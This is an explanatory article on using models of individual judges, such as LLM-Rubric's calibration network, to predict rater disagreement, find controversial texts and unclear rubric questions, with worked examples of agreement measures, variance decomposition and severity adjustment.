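# Using predicted disagreement among judges to find controversial texts and unclear rubric questions

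## Judges, rubrics and the idea of predicting disagreement

Many organisations rely on people to rate texts. Teachers grade essays, lawyers sort documents by relevance to a case, and chatbot companies pay people to score conversations. To make the scores comparable, an organisation usually writes a rubric, which is a set of questions, each with a short list of allowed answers. A judge is a person who reads a text and answers the rubric's questions about it, and each answer is a rating.

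One such question, about conciseness, comes from *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for predicting how individual judges will rate conversations with a chatbot. A rating of 1 means all of the chatbot's replies could have been shorter, a 2 means more than half could have been, and a 3 means half or fewer could have been. A 4 means every reply is concise and of an appropriate length.

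Suppose three judges, Ana, Ben and Carla, read a conversation in which a chatbot gives four replies about setting up a server. Ana thinks the background in the replies would help a beginner, so she chooses 4. Ben finds three of the replies padded and chooses 2. Carla sees a few words she could cut from every reply, so she chooses 1. The average is 2.3, which doesn't match any judge's choice or show that they disagreed.

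All three judges may have been careful. Hashemi and colleagues point out that reasonable judges can differ in which qualities they like in a text, how they weigh several qualities together, and how they turn an impression into a number. The professional judges in their study used the 1–4 scale in very different ways when they rated overall satisfaction.

### Why predict disagreement when judges could simply be asked

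Having many judges rate every text would show which texts divide them, but it is expensive. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, ran experiments in which paid online workers labelled sentences from medical texts, and the spread of answers became stable only at about 15 workers per sentence. At the time, often more than 90 percent of examples had only one annotator each. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, put the usual number now at three to five ratings per item. However, dataset makers often merge these ratings into one answer before release, and many datasets lack the identifiers that would show which ratings came from the same person.

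Even a carefully made dataset like LLM-Rubric's has large gaps. Three judges drawn at random from a pool of 24 rated each of its 250 artificial conversations. This gives at most 750 comparisons between two judges, spread over 276 possible pairs. An average pair therefore had fewer than three conversations in common, which is far too few to learn how two people differ. The dataset also has 223 conversations with real users, but only the user rated each one, so disagreement between judges couldn't be measured.

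The judges also change from text to text. A conversation that happened to reach three people like Ana would look like an undisputed 4, even if Carla would have disagreed. Such changes are common, for instance because online workers often choose their own assignments and may stop after a few items. Some statistical tests for whether a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) can stand in for a human rater need the same people to rate every item, and 11 of the 20 datasets assembled in *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) did not meet the tests' requirements.

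A model of the individual judges can fill in the missing ratings. LLM-Rubric asks a language model the rubric's questions about a text. A small neural network, trained on the judges' past ratings, then turns the answers into a probability for each rating a particular judge might give. These probabilities are the judge's predicted rating distribution for the text. The network can predict a distribution for each of the 24 judges on the same conversation, even one that nobody has rated. Only real ratings can show whether the predicted agreement and disagreement match what the judges would have done.

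### The suggestion in Appendix K

In Appendix K of the LLM-Rubric paper, Hashemi and colleagues list possible uses for the predicted probabilities. The last, which they describe in two sentences, is using such predictions to repair a rubric. They distinguish between difficult and controversial texts. A text is difficult when the model is unsure what a given judge would say. For example, it might give Ana roughly equal chances of choosing 1, 2, 3 or 4. A text is controversial when the model predicts that two judges will disagree more than usual. For example, it might be nearly certain that Ana will choose 4 and Carla will choose 1.

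"More than usual" matters because some judges consistently give lower ratings than others. If Carla rates almost everything a point below Ana, a one-point gap between their ratings of a conversation has little to do with that conversation. Their usual difference would not fully explain a three-point gap.

This proposal uses difficult texts to improve the questions put to the language model, and controversial texts to improve the questions put to people. The two sets of questions can differ, though Hashemi and colleagues used the same ones for convenience. They don't explain the reasoning, but it is easy to reconstruct. The network's only information about a conversation is the language model's answers about it. If Ana's rating is still very uncertain given those answers, a better or additional question to the language model might capture whatever she is responding to. If the network confidently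 predicts opposite ratings for Ana and Carla, further information about the text is less necessary. Perhaps they understand the human question differently, and clearer wording would bring their ratings closer together.

Both halves of this are plausible, but either could be wrong. A judge who would answer differently on another day also looks unpredictable, and asking a language model a new question won't change that. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), reports that Abercrombie and colleagues found annotators contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. And Ana and Carla may understand the question in the same way but like different things.

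Hashemi and colleagues proposed the idea but did not test it. They measured how well the network predicts individual ratings, but did not check whether judges split on texts where the network would predict disagreement, or rewrite any questions to see if agreement improved. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a later study that used language models as judges, found that clarifying contested parts of a rubric made the models agree more with each other on one dataset, but not with human experts. Most other evidence comes from research on single steps of the process, often done for other purposes.

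### Where disagreement comes from

The suggestion builds on an older view that disagreement carries information. Aroyo and Welty argued that "disagreement is not noise but signal", and that disagreement about any one example can come from the text, the available categories, or the person choosing among them. They were objecting to a long-standing view among dataset builders, who took disagreement as a sign of a badly defined task or badly trained annotators and tried to get rid of it.

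Their medical work has examples of each. Workers read a sentence with two highlighted terms and chose the relation it expressed between them, such as "treats" or "causes". One sentence said that, with antibiotics in short supply during World War II, DDT was used to control the insects that carry typhus. The workers disagreed about this sentence, since a careful reader may infer that antibiotics treat typhus, while a quicker reader will find no such claim. They all agreed about a sentence that plainly called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. The task was the same in both cases, so the DDT sentence itself probably caused the disagreement.

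Another sentence linked a group of drugs to a disease seen in patients who had taken them. Some workers chose "causes" and others "side effect". Both answers are reasonable, and Aroyo and Welty found that even experts could not tell which of the two a sentence expressed. The workers disagreed because the allowed answers required a distinction that ordinary sentences seldom make.

Disagreement can also come from the workers. Some are careless, and to find them Aroyo and Welty looked for people who consistently disagreed with the crowd and generally did not agree with anyone else either. But a conscientious person can also disagree with the crowd. Medical experts marked a causal relation in a sentence about haemophilia and a joint disease because they knew the relation was real. The crowd read the sentence more literally and did not mark it.

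Later writers have kept this division under various names. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) restates it as ambiguity in the input, unclear guidelines, and differences in the annotators' background or understanding of the task. Xu and Jurgens, who reviewed more than 110 works, distinguish data, task and annotator factors. They add that the factors interact, so the same text can be clear under one question and ambiguous under another. For example, it is hard to judge whether the replies in the server conversation "could have been shorter", but it would be easy to judge whether the chatbot repeated itself.

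The main difficulty with the Appendix K suggestion is that Ana's 4, Ben's 2 and Carla's 1 fit all three explanations. The replies may contain background that only some users need, in which case the split reflects a real feature of the conversation and it makes sense to record it. Or the rubric question may be poorly worded. Almost any reply could be shorter, so Carla may have reached a 1 by reading the question literally, while Ana focused on the phrase about appropriate length in the description of a 4. In that case, the question needs rewriting. Or Carla may be strict about everything, in which case it makes sense to allow for her strictness when comparing her scores with the others'.

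We cannot tell which of these is right from the ratings alone, or from predictions trained on them. Hashemi and colleagues go straight from a controversial text to the human questions, which is right only in the second case. In practice, people tend to assume instead that the data are bad. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites research in which managers of annotation projects often treated every low-agreement item as an error, although widespread low agreement more likely means that the task is ambiguous or impossible. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) also warns against reading low agreement as evidence of poor data.

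### Measuring error and agreement

Research on these problems relies on a few standard measures, which are easy to confuse.

Root-mean-square error, or RMSE, measures how far predictions fall from the ratings that judges gave. It is the square root of the average squared difference between the two. If a model predicts 3.5 for Ana, 2 for Ben and 2 for Carla, and they give 4, 2 and 1, the errors are 0.5, 0 and 1, and the RMSE is about 0.65 points on the scale. Because the errors are squared, one large error raises the RMSE more than several small ones with the same total. An RMSE is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the LLM-Rubric data, always guessing the average satisfaction rating gives an RMSE of 0.82, so a model needs a lower RMSE than that to show that its predictions capture anything about particular judges or texts.

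Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relationship. Pearson's correlation measures how well a straight line fits the relationship, while Spearman's and Kendall's compare only the order of the ratings. None of them measures whether judges give the same ratings. If Ana gives four conversations 2, 3, 3 and 4, and Carla gives them 1, 2, 2 and 3, their correlation is 1 even though they never give the same conversation the same rating. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, reject Cronbach's alpha, a popular statistic, for the same reason, since it measures how consistently people rate but not how much they agree.

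For agreement itself, the simplest measure is the percentage of texts on which two judges give the same answer. The trouble is that some matches happen by luck, and more of them when there are few answers to choose from or when one answer is very common. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It can fall below 0 when people disagree systematically. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) includes an example that shows how much correcting for chance can matter. Two people, Meg and Owen, label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six of them. Because 14 of their 20 answers are 0, shuffling the answers at random would produce disagreement about 44 percent of the time. They disagree 40 percent of the time, so alpha is 0.095, barely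 above chance.

Alpha works with any number of judges and with missing ratings, so it suits the incomplete datasets described above. A text with only one rating contributes nothing, because there is no other rating to compare it with. On a numerical scale, alpha can also treat a disagreement between 1 and 4 as worse than one between 3 and 4. In another of Krippendorff's examples, the same ratings give an alpha of 0.74 when all disagreements count equally and 0.85 when they are weighted by the squared distance between ratings.

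There is no single threshold for a good alpha. Hayes and Krippendorff call 0.76 "modest" for five people rating the tone of newspaper articles. For more subjective tasks, Omar and colleagues take 0.2 as enough to show that raters share some signal.

A high alpha also does not show that the answers are valid, in the sense of measuring what the rubric's owner wanted to know. Aroyo and Welty cite annotation guidelines from 2002 under which geographic relations "are assumed to be static". The guidelines therefore treat a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" as placing her in the capital. Annotators who follow the rule will agree on an answer that contradicts a natural reading of the sentence.

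## Building a model that predicts each judge's ratings

### Collecting the ratings

A model like LLM-Rubric is trained on a list of ratings, each of which gives the text, the rubric question, the judge and the judge's answer. The list can have gaps. Hashemi and colleagues point out that different judges can answer different questions about a text, and that an organisation can add texts, questions and judges over time and then retrain the model. But every rating needs the judge's identity, which is hard to recover later if nobody recorded it.

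Which judges to include depends on whose disagreements matter. Hashemi and colleagues suggest training on everyone's ratings but basing final scores on a set of trusted judges, such as the experienced lawyers in a document review. For repairing a rubric, it makes sense to include the people who will keep using it. A model trained on ratings from 24 professional annotators may predict their disagreements but miss a question that only customers find confusing.

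LLM-Rubric's dataset gives some idea of how many ratings are enough. It has 250 artificial conversations, covering 50 topics about Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, with five chatbot set-ups for each topic. Each conversation went to three judges. They completed 741 questionnaires, or about 31 per judge, though the load was uneven (standard deviation 13). In the other nine cases, the judge answered that the text was not a conversation between a user and an assistant and skipped the remaining questions.

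To see whether fewer questionnaires would be enough, Hashemi and colleagues trained their network on random portions of the data, 50 times for each size, and tested it on the conversations with real users. It already did reasonably well with 20 percent of the questionnaires, about six per judge, and had nearly stopped improving by 80 percent, about 25 per judge. This is encouraging for small organisations, but the results are averages for one question, overall satisfaction. A model can do well on average before it has learned how Ana differs from Carla, so 30 questionnaires per judge is better treated as a minimum than as a target.

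Judges should also rate some of the same texts. If Carla rates only bad conversations and Ana only good ones, Carla's low ratings could come from her strictness or from the conversations. The language model's answers help a little because they describe every text in the same terms, but they often match human judgements poorly. Assigning texts at random also helps, since each judge then gets a similar mix. Shared texts are also needed to test whether judges disagree where the model predicts they will.

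The organisation could get this overlap cheaply by having every judge rate the same small set of texts. If all 24 judges rated the same ten conversations, every pair of judges would have ten conversations in common, compared with fewer than three for an average pair in LLM-Rubric. This would take 240 questionnaires, and the organisation could spread the rest of its budget over other texts.

### From a language model's answers to a judge's ratings

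The language model in LLM-Rubric answers nine questions about each conversation. Q₁ to Q₈ cover naturalness, four aspects of sources and citations, redundancy, conciseness and the number of exchanges. The main question, Q₀, is about overall satisfaction, rated on a scale from 1 to 4. Each question goes into a separate prompt, so one answer cannot influence another.

Hashemi and colleagues keep the probability of every allowed answer, not just the most likely one. When rating the server conversation for conciseness, the language model might give 10 percent to a 1, 20 percent to a 2, 45 percent to a 3 and 25 percent to a 4. The probabilities for all nine questions, about 35 numbers, form a list called x.

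The small neural network, which Hashemi and colleagues call the calibration network, then turns x into the predicted rating distribution of a judge, a:

z₁ = σ((W₁ + W₁ᵃ)[1; x])

z₂ = σ((W₂ + W₂ᵃ)[1; z₁])

p̂ₐ(yᵢ | T, Qᵢ) = softmax((Vᵢ + Vᵢᵃ)[1; z₂])

The first line multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through σ, a fixed function that lets the network represent more than straight-line relationships. The second line does the same with the output of the first. In the third, softmax converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1. The left-hand side is the probability that judge a gives the answer yᵢ to question Qᵢ about the text T. The 1 in front of each list lets the network add constants that are the same for every text.

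The weights W₁, W₂ and Vᵢ are the same for all judges. Weights with a superscript a belong to one judge, and the network adds them to the shared ones. As a simplified example, suppose the shared weights raise predicted satisfaction by 0.5 when the replies are concise. If Ana's adjustment is −0.4 and Carla's is +0.6, conciseness raises Ana's predicted rating by only 0.1 but Carla's by 1.1. A judge's constants can also raise or lower all their predicted ratings, so the network can represent how severe the judge is. Xu and Jurgens call this partial pooling, and found that the most successful models of disagreement use some form of it. Predictions for a judge with few ratings can still draw on what the network has learned from the other judges.

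Training adjusts the weights to make the judges' real answers as probable as possible. Formally, it maximises this sum over all the recorded ratings:

Σ log p̂ₐ(yᵢᵃ | T, Qᵢ)

where yᵢᵃ is the answer that judge a actually gave. The logarithm makes confident mistakes costly. If Ana chose 4, a prediction that gave this a 50 percent chance adds −0.7 to the sum, while one that gave it a 1 percent chance adds −4.6.

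The network first trains on the answers to all nine questions, then only on the answers to Q₀. The first phase gives it nine times as many answers to learn from, and the second adapts it to the question of interest. An organisation repairing the conciseness question would use that question in the second phase instead. Both phases stop early, before the network memorises the training data. The risk is real because even the smallest version that Hashemi and colleagues tried has several hundred weights for each judge, and the average judge completed only 31 questionnaires.

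The predicted mean rating is the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities:

ŷᵢᵃ = Σ yᵢ · p̂ₐ(yᵢ | T, Qᵢ)

If Ana's predicted probabilities of giving ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.05, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6, her predicted mean rating is 3.45. A simpler network could predict this mean directly, but Hashemi and colleagues found in pilot experiments that predicting the whole distribution was slightly more accurate. The distribution also shows how uncertain the prediction of Ana's rating is.

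The network receives only the language model's answers, so two conversations with the same answers get the same predictions. This is a serious limitation for finding controversial texts. Suppose Ana and Carla disagree about the server conversation because it explains things for beginners. If none of the nine answers reflects this, the network cannot predict their disagreement. Hashemi and colleagues suggest adding more questions or a numerical summary of the text itself, at some risk of overfitting.

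### How accurate the predictions were

Hashemi and colleagues tested the predictions of overall satisfaction in two ways. First, they split the artificial conversations into five parts and predicted the ratings in each part with a network trained on the other four, keeping all the ratings of a conversation in the same part. Second, they trained the network on all the artificial conversations and predicted how 13 of the judges had rated their own conversations with the chatbot. The table shows the RMSE for each method.

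| Prediction | Artificial conversations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The average rating every time | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| The language model's own answer to Q₀ | 0.856 | 0.901 |
| Calibration network with only the answer to Q₀ | 0.801 | 0.784 |
| Full LLM-Rubric | 0.396 | 0.422 |
| LLM-Rubric without judge-specific weights | not reported | 0.601 |

The language model's own answer was a worse prediction than the average rating, and adjusting it for each judge barely helped. The error halved only when the network also had the answers to the other eight questions. Removing the judge-specific weights made the predictions worse than skipping either phase of training or leaving out any one question did, which is good evidence for modelling judges separately.

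The correlations are much less impressive, and Hashemi and colleagues call them the more important measure. Pearson's correlation between predicted and real ratings was 0.40 for the artificial conversations and 0.35 for the real ones. These figures are hard to reconcile with the errors. A model whose error is half that of guessing the average accounts for about three-quarters of the variance in the ratings, so its correlation with them must be at least 0.87. Hashemi and colleagues do not explain the difference. Relying on the low error alone would therefore be unwise, especially as a model can reduce its error by learning each judge's usual rating without learning which texts divide the judges.

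In another experiment, they gave the network each judge's real answers to the other eight questions, and the error on real conversations fell to 0.289, with a correlation of 0.72. So the main weakness was probably the language model's answers, not the way the network combined them.

When they removed the judge-specific weights from this better-informed network, the error rose to 0.389. They then fitted a curve for each judge that could shift or stretch the predicted scores but not reverse their order, and the error fell back to 0.302. So in this experiment, the judge-specific weights mostly captured how each judge used the 1–4 scale, and only a little of how they weighed different qualities. This is a problem for finding controversial texts, because those are the texts on which judges disagree more than their usual ways of using the scale would explain.

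Hashemi and colleagues also checked calibration, or how closely the predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. If the network predicts a 30 percent chance of a 4 in each of 100 cases, about 30 of those ratings should be 4s. On artificial conversations outside the training data, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was under 5 percentage points for each of the four ratings. This is encouraging because measures of spread rely on these probabilities. But the check covered the dataset as a whole, so the network could pass while being overconfident about Ana's ratings and underconfident about Carla's.

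All these results come from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. A current model would probably answer the nine questions better, which would narrow the gap between its own answer and LLM-Rubric's predictions. LLM-Rubric would still need judge-specific weights, because no single answer can match both Ana's 4 and Carla's 1.

### One output layer per judge

If a few judges have each rated thousands of texts, a neural network can learn to predict each judge's ratings from the text. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) uses BERT, an early language model that converts a text into a list of numbers. The network uses the same BERT model for all judges but has a separate output layer for each one, which turns the numbers into that judge's predicted label.

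They trained it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled as hate speech or not, averaging about 4,800 posts each. Sharing most of the network cut training time to 22 minutes, compared with 158 for 18 separate models. It also made predictions of individual labels more accurate. The F1 score, which falls with both false alarms and missed cases, was 63.2 out of 100, compared with 60.9 for the separate models.

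Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also tested something close to the Appendix K idea. For each post, they compared the variance of the 18 predicted labels with the variance of the real ones. Predicted variance correlated more strongly with real variance than two standard measures of a model's uncertainty did. Those measures were the confidence of a model trained on majority votes and how much that model's output changed when they randomly switched off parts of it. On a second dataset, of emotions in Reddit posts, predicted variance was again the best measure for five of six emotions, and for all six when they left out annotators with few labels.

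This supports using the spread of predictions to find texts that divide people, with two qualifications. First, most Gab posts had only three real labels, so the annotators could only be unanimous or split two to one, which is a crude measure of disagreement. Second, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained another model to predict the variance directly from the text, and it did about as well, with a correlation of 0.47. Modelling each annotator helped show who would disagree, but it gave no clear advantage in predicting the amount of disagreement.

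The emotion dataset also shows how much data this method needs. Of its 82 annotators, 29 had labelled fewer than 1,000 posts. Some emotions were rare. Annotators marked fear in only 1.6 percent of posts on average, so even 1,000 labels would include about 16 examples of it. Some annotators had no examples of a given emotion. With everyone included, the network predicted the majority label better than an ordinary model for only two of the six emotions. Without those 29 annotators, it did so for four, although the results still overlapped.

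The same problem can arise with a rubric. If Ben has rated 500 conversations but given only two of them a 1, a model has little chance of learning what he considers a 1. So it makes sense to count how often each judge has used each answer, as well as their total number of ratings.

### Large pools of judges

When the judges are thousands of online workers with a few ratings each, a separate output layer for every worker would take a lot of computation and have little data to learn from. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a design borrowed from film recommendation systems. Its model learns a short list of numbers, called an embedding, for each worker. It combines this with embeddings for the worker's demographic groups and for the text to predict the worker's rating. People who rate similarly can end up with similar embeddings, so the model can use one person's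 ratings to help predict another's.

Gordon and colleagues trained the model on 107,620 social media comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 had rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4, and everyone in the pool had rated at least 20 comments. On new comments, the model's predictions of individuals' ratings were off by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.81 for a version given people's demographic groups but not their identities, and 0.90 for a model that made one prediction for everybody. Most of the improvement therefore came from individual differences that group membership does not explain. An organisation that predicts disagreement only from its judges' age, gender or politics should expect a much smaller improvement.

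Gordon and colleagues warn that such a model can rely too much on other people's ratings, especially when it has little data about someone. This could hide the disagreements that matter most here. If Carla reads a question in an unusual way but has rated only a few texts, the model may predict that she will answer like everyone else.

A model can also predict ratings for groups of judges. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how much they agree with each other and predicts the labels of each cluster. Across several datasets, this was more accurate than modelling every annotator separately or using majority votes. Clusters may also be more useful than individuals for rubric repair, since two groups that consistently disagree could be reading the question differently. However, this approach loses the disagreement within each cluster. Fleisig and colleagues instead built a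 model that uses descriptions of the raters, so it could in principle predict ratings from people who have not rated anything yet.

### Asking a language model to imitate a judge

A capable language model may be able to predict Ana's ratings without further training. You can give it some of her past ratings, or a description of her, and ask how she would rate a new text.

Language models have predicted annotators' ratings fairly well from their past ratings. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to predict individual annotators' labels in four datasets. For one entry, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and other language models ten past ratings from each annotator. In one dataset, four people rated how closely two questions matched in meaning, from −5 to 5. GPT-4o's predictions were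 off by about 1.3 points on average, compared with 3.6 for always guessing the most common answer. For irony in social media posts, where 506 annotators answered only yes or no, the error rate fell by much less, from 32 to 29 percent.

The models also learned individual rating habits. One of the four people in the first dataset gave 0 far more often than the others, and the models tended to predict 0 more often for that person. They never predicted 0 for two people who seldom gave it.

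However, Ignatev and colleagues noticed that the models often predicted unanimity for texts that looked straightforward but had divided people. In one example, someone reminisces about the coins they used when a rupee was a day's salary, and another user replies, "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators thought the reply was ironic, although nothing in the first post gives an obvious reason for irony. Missing such texts is a serious weakness when the goal is to find controversial ones, because an organisation needs help finding the unexpected splits. It can often guess for itself that an obviously provocative text will divide its judges.

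Leonardelli and colleagues describe another team in the competition that trained a language model first on more than 40 datasets with a lot of human disagreement, and then on the competition's own data. To predict a person's answer, the team put as many of that person's past ratings into the prompt as possible.

Descriptions of people, or personas, have a weaker record. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) described the demographics of various annotators to Llama 2, a small model by today's standards, and asked it to label texts as those annotators. In a dataset of tweets about Brexit, the six human annotators had an alpha of 0.35, while the simulated ones had between 0.58 and 0.81, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. In a dataset of abusive conversations with chatbots, the human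 alpha was 0.65 and the simulated alpha was between 0.60 and 0.91. A model that exaggerates agreement would miss many controversial texts.

The simulated people also failed to match the right humans. In the chatbot dataset, seven of the eight real annotators most resembled the same persona, a white British woman called Olivia, and six of the eight personas were no annotator's closest match. In the Brexit dataset, the persona of a Muslim migrant matched two annotators from the group with a Western background.

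A richer description may not be enough either. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) based personas for GPT-4o on two experts' doctoral theses and had it label 825 utterances as each expert. The labels matched the experts' consensus only about 40 percent of the time. The study did not compare GPT-4o's labels with each expert's own, so it does not show how well GPT-4o imitated either of them. Newer language models may imitate people better. But an organisation that has Ana's past ratings has little reason to describe her instead, and ten ratings are enough for a quick trial before it trains anything.

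### Predicting the amount of disagreement directly

The simplest alternative is to train a model on texts with several ratings each to predict, from the text alone, how much people will disagree about it. Training doesn't require judge identifiers, so it can use the many datasets that lack them.

Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, predicted annotator disagreement in five datasets, including offensive posts, moral dilemmas and restaurant reviews. They defined disagreement as the share of annotators who did not choose the most common answer, so a two-to-one split counts as 0.33. The RMSE for offensive posts was about 0.29, nearly as large as the difference between a unanimous vote and a two-to-one split. Across the five datasets, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.41.

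Adding the demographics of all three annotators to the text at once did not help. Adding one annotator's demographics at a time reduced the error for offensive posts to about 0.18, but it also repeated every text three times in the data, which Wan and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the gain.

Even an accurate prediction of this kind would lack information needed to repair a rubric. Gordon and colleagues object that it gives the amount of disagreement but not who disagrees or why. Suppose a model predicts that half of the ratings of the server conversation will be 1s and half will be 4s, which is a variance of 2.25. Perhaps half of the judges would certainly choose 1 and the other half 4, or perhaps every judge is equally likely to choose either. The variance is the same, but the conversation is controversial in the first case and difficult in the second, and Appendix K recommends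 a different repair for each. The prediction also cannot show whether the 1s come from people who give everything a 1. A direct model is still an easy way to choose which texts to send to more judges, and their ratings can then help to train a model that tells the judges apart.

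## Computing a disagreement score for a text

A trained model can predict each judge's rating distribution for each text. With 24 judges and 250 conversations, that makes 6,000 distributions for each rubric question, which is too many to read. A disagreement score reduces them to one or two numbers per text so that an organisation can rank its texts. The total variance of the predictions is not enough to find controversial texts, because it can be the same for a difficult text and a controversial one.

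### Splitting the variance

The pooled predictions for a text are the ratings we would get by repeatedly choosing a judge at random and drawing a rating from that judge's predicted distribution. Let μₐ and σₐ² be the mean and variance of judge a's predicted distribution, and let μ̄ be the average of all the judges' predicted means.

A rating's distance from μ̄ is the sum of its distance from the judge's own mean, y − μₐ, and the distance of that mean from the average, μₐ − μ̄. Squaring the sum also produces a product of the two distances, but this averages out to zero, because a judge's ratings above and below the judge's own mean cancel out. The average squared distance for judge a is therefore σₐ² + (μₐ − μ̄)². Averaging over all n judges gives a standard result called the law of total variance:

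total variance = (1/n) Σ σₐ² + (1/n) Σ (μₐ − μ̄)²

The sum with σₐ² is the within-judge spread, and the sum with μₐ − μ̄ is the between-judge spread.

Take the earlier example, in which half of the predicted ratings are 1s and half are 4s. Either of these texts would fit:

- Text 1: Ana and Carla are each equally likely to choose 1 or 4.
- Text 2: Carla will certainly choose 1, and Ana will certainly choose 4.

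For both texts, every rating is 1.5 points from the mean of 2.5, so the total variance is 1.5², or 2.25. For Text 1, both judges have a predicted mean of 2.5, so the between-judge variance is 0 and all 2.25 is within judges. For Text 2, neither judge's predicted distribution has any variance, so all 2.25 is between judges.

Most predictions fall between these extremes. If Ana's probabilities of choosing 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.05, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6, her mean is 3.45 and her variance 0.65. If Carla's are 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, her mean is 1.75 and her variance 0.79. The within-judge and between-judge spreads are both 0.72, for a total of 1.44. Ana's predicted rating is higher, but both predictions are uncertain.

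The decomposition also works for units larger than a text. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score whole policies, and an organisation could score a rubric question by averaging over texts.

When the judges are language models, we can easily measure both parts directly by running each model several times on the same text. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for language models in the German public sector, did this with three model judges. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) was two to four times as large between judges as between runs of the same judge, which makes the variance about 5 to 17 times as large. Some of the disagreement had little to do with particular texts. On one measure, one judge's scores averaged 0.898 and another's 0.823, and the gap persisted across samples.

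### Removing severity

A text is controversial when judges disagree about it more than they usually do, so a persistent gap like this should not count. A judge's severity is the average of μₐ − μ̄ over a large set of texts. Subtracting it from the judge's predicted mean for each text removes the gap. The adjusted spread is the variance of these adjusted means across judges.

Suppose Ana usually rates one point above Carla. With only these two judges, Ana's severity is +0.5 and Carla's is −0.5, where a negative number means a stricter judge. The table shows two texts with the same raw spread.

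| Predicted means | Raw between-judge spread | Means after adjustment | Adjusted spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla 2, Ana 3 | 0.25 | Carla 2.5, Ana 2.5 | 0 |
| Carla 3, Ana 2 | 0.25 | Carla 3.5, Ana 1.5 | 1 |

Carla is usually stricter than Ana, which fully explains a 2 from Carla and a 3 from Ana. A higher rating from Carla than from Ana is worth investigating, because something about the text or the question has reversed their usual order.

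Hashemi and colleagues give no formula for "more than usual", so it could also refer only to the size of the gap. Ana and Carla are usually one point apart and are one point apart in both rows, so neither text would be unusual by that measure. Keeping track of who gives the higher score seems better for repairing a rubric, because the judges' usual difference in severity cannot explain a reversal.

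The model's predictions are a better basis for calculating severity than the judges' real ratings. Each judge has rated different texts, so a low average may only mean that the judge received bad ones, whereas the predictions cover every judge on every text. The predictions should be for texts like the ones the organisation wants to rank, since a judge who is strict about technical conversations may be generous about casual ones.

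Subtracting a constant works poorly near the ends of the scale. Ana usually rates a point above Carla, but she can't when Carla has already chosen the highest rating. If a conversation is so good that both would certainly give it a 4, their adjusted means are 3.5 and 4.5, and the adjusted spread is 0.25 even though they agree completely. One solution is to calculate the usual gap separately for texts with low, medium and high average ratings.

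The raw spread has the opposite problem, because its maximum shrinks as the average nears either end of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 4, the total variance can't exceed (μ̄ − 1)(4 − μ̄), which is 2.25 when the average is 2.5 but only 0.29 when it is 3.9. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), the standard deviation across five model judges peaked at 4.2 points where the average score was about 6, and fell to 1.1 and 0.7 at the two ends of the scale. The paper attributes the peak to real ambiguity in what the judges were measuring. Ambiguity may explain some of it, but a limited scale would produce a similar pattern by itself. Comparing texts with similar averages helps here too.

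Judges can also differ in how much of the scale they use. If Ana's ratings run from 1 to 4 while Carla's stay between 2 and 3, they will seem to disagree about every very good or very bad text. Dividing each judge's adjusted means by the standard deviation of those means over many texts corrects for this, but exaggerates small differences for judges who hardly vary. Hashemi and colleagues suggest a more elaborate alternative, in which the model could treat each rating as a rounded version of an underlying opinion, with different rounding points for each judge, and compare the opinions instead.

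### Level noise and pattern noise

The same distinction appears in *Noise*, a 2021 book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the business professor Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They use "noise" to mean unwanted variability in judgements that ought to be identical, such as different prison sentences for the same crime. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the book to cancer treatment, gives its main formula:

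system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise comes from judges who consistently score higher or lower than others, like an oncologist who always marks a larger area for radiation. Pattern noise comes from judges who respond differently to particular cases, like oncologists who differ only about certain kinds of tumour. Part of pattern noise is stable, and the rest, called occasion noise, comes from passing influences such as tiredness.

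Severity and adjusted spread correspond closely to level noise and stable pattern noise, respectively. Averaged over the texts used to calculate severity, the raw between-judge spread equals the variance of the judges' severities plus the average adjusted spread. As far as the model can predict them, that variance is the square of level noise, and the average adjusted spread is the square of stable pattern noise. Occasion noise makes a judge less predictable, so it adds to the within-judge spread.

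An Econlib review of Kahneman and colleagues' book quotes their view that noise is "mostly a product not of level differences but of interactions" between judges and cases. If level noise were most of the problem, adjusting scores for severity would be enough and rewriting questions would achieve little. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 reviews of grant applications at four Norwegian funders and measured how far each score was from the average score for the same application. Stable differences between reviewers explained only 3.1 percent of the variation in this distance, differences between applications explained 24.1 percent, and 55.2 percent was unexplained.

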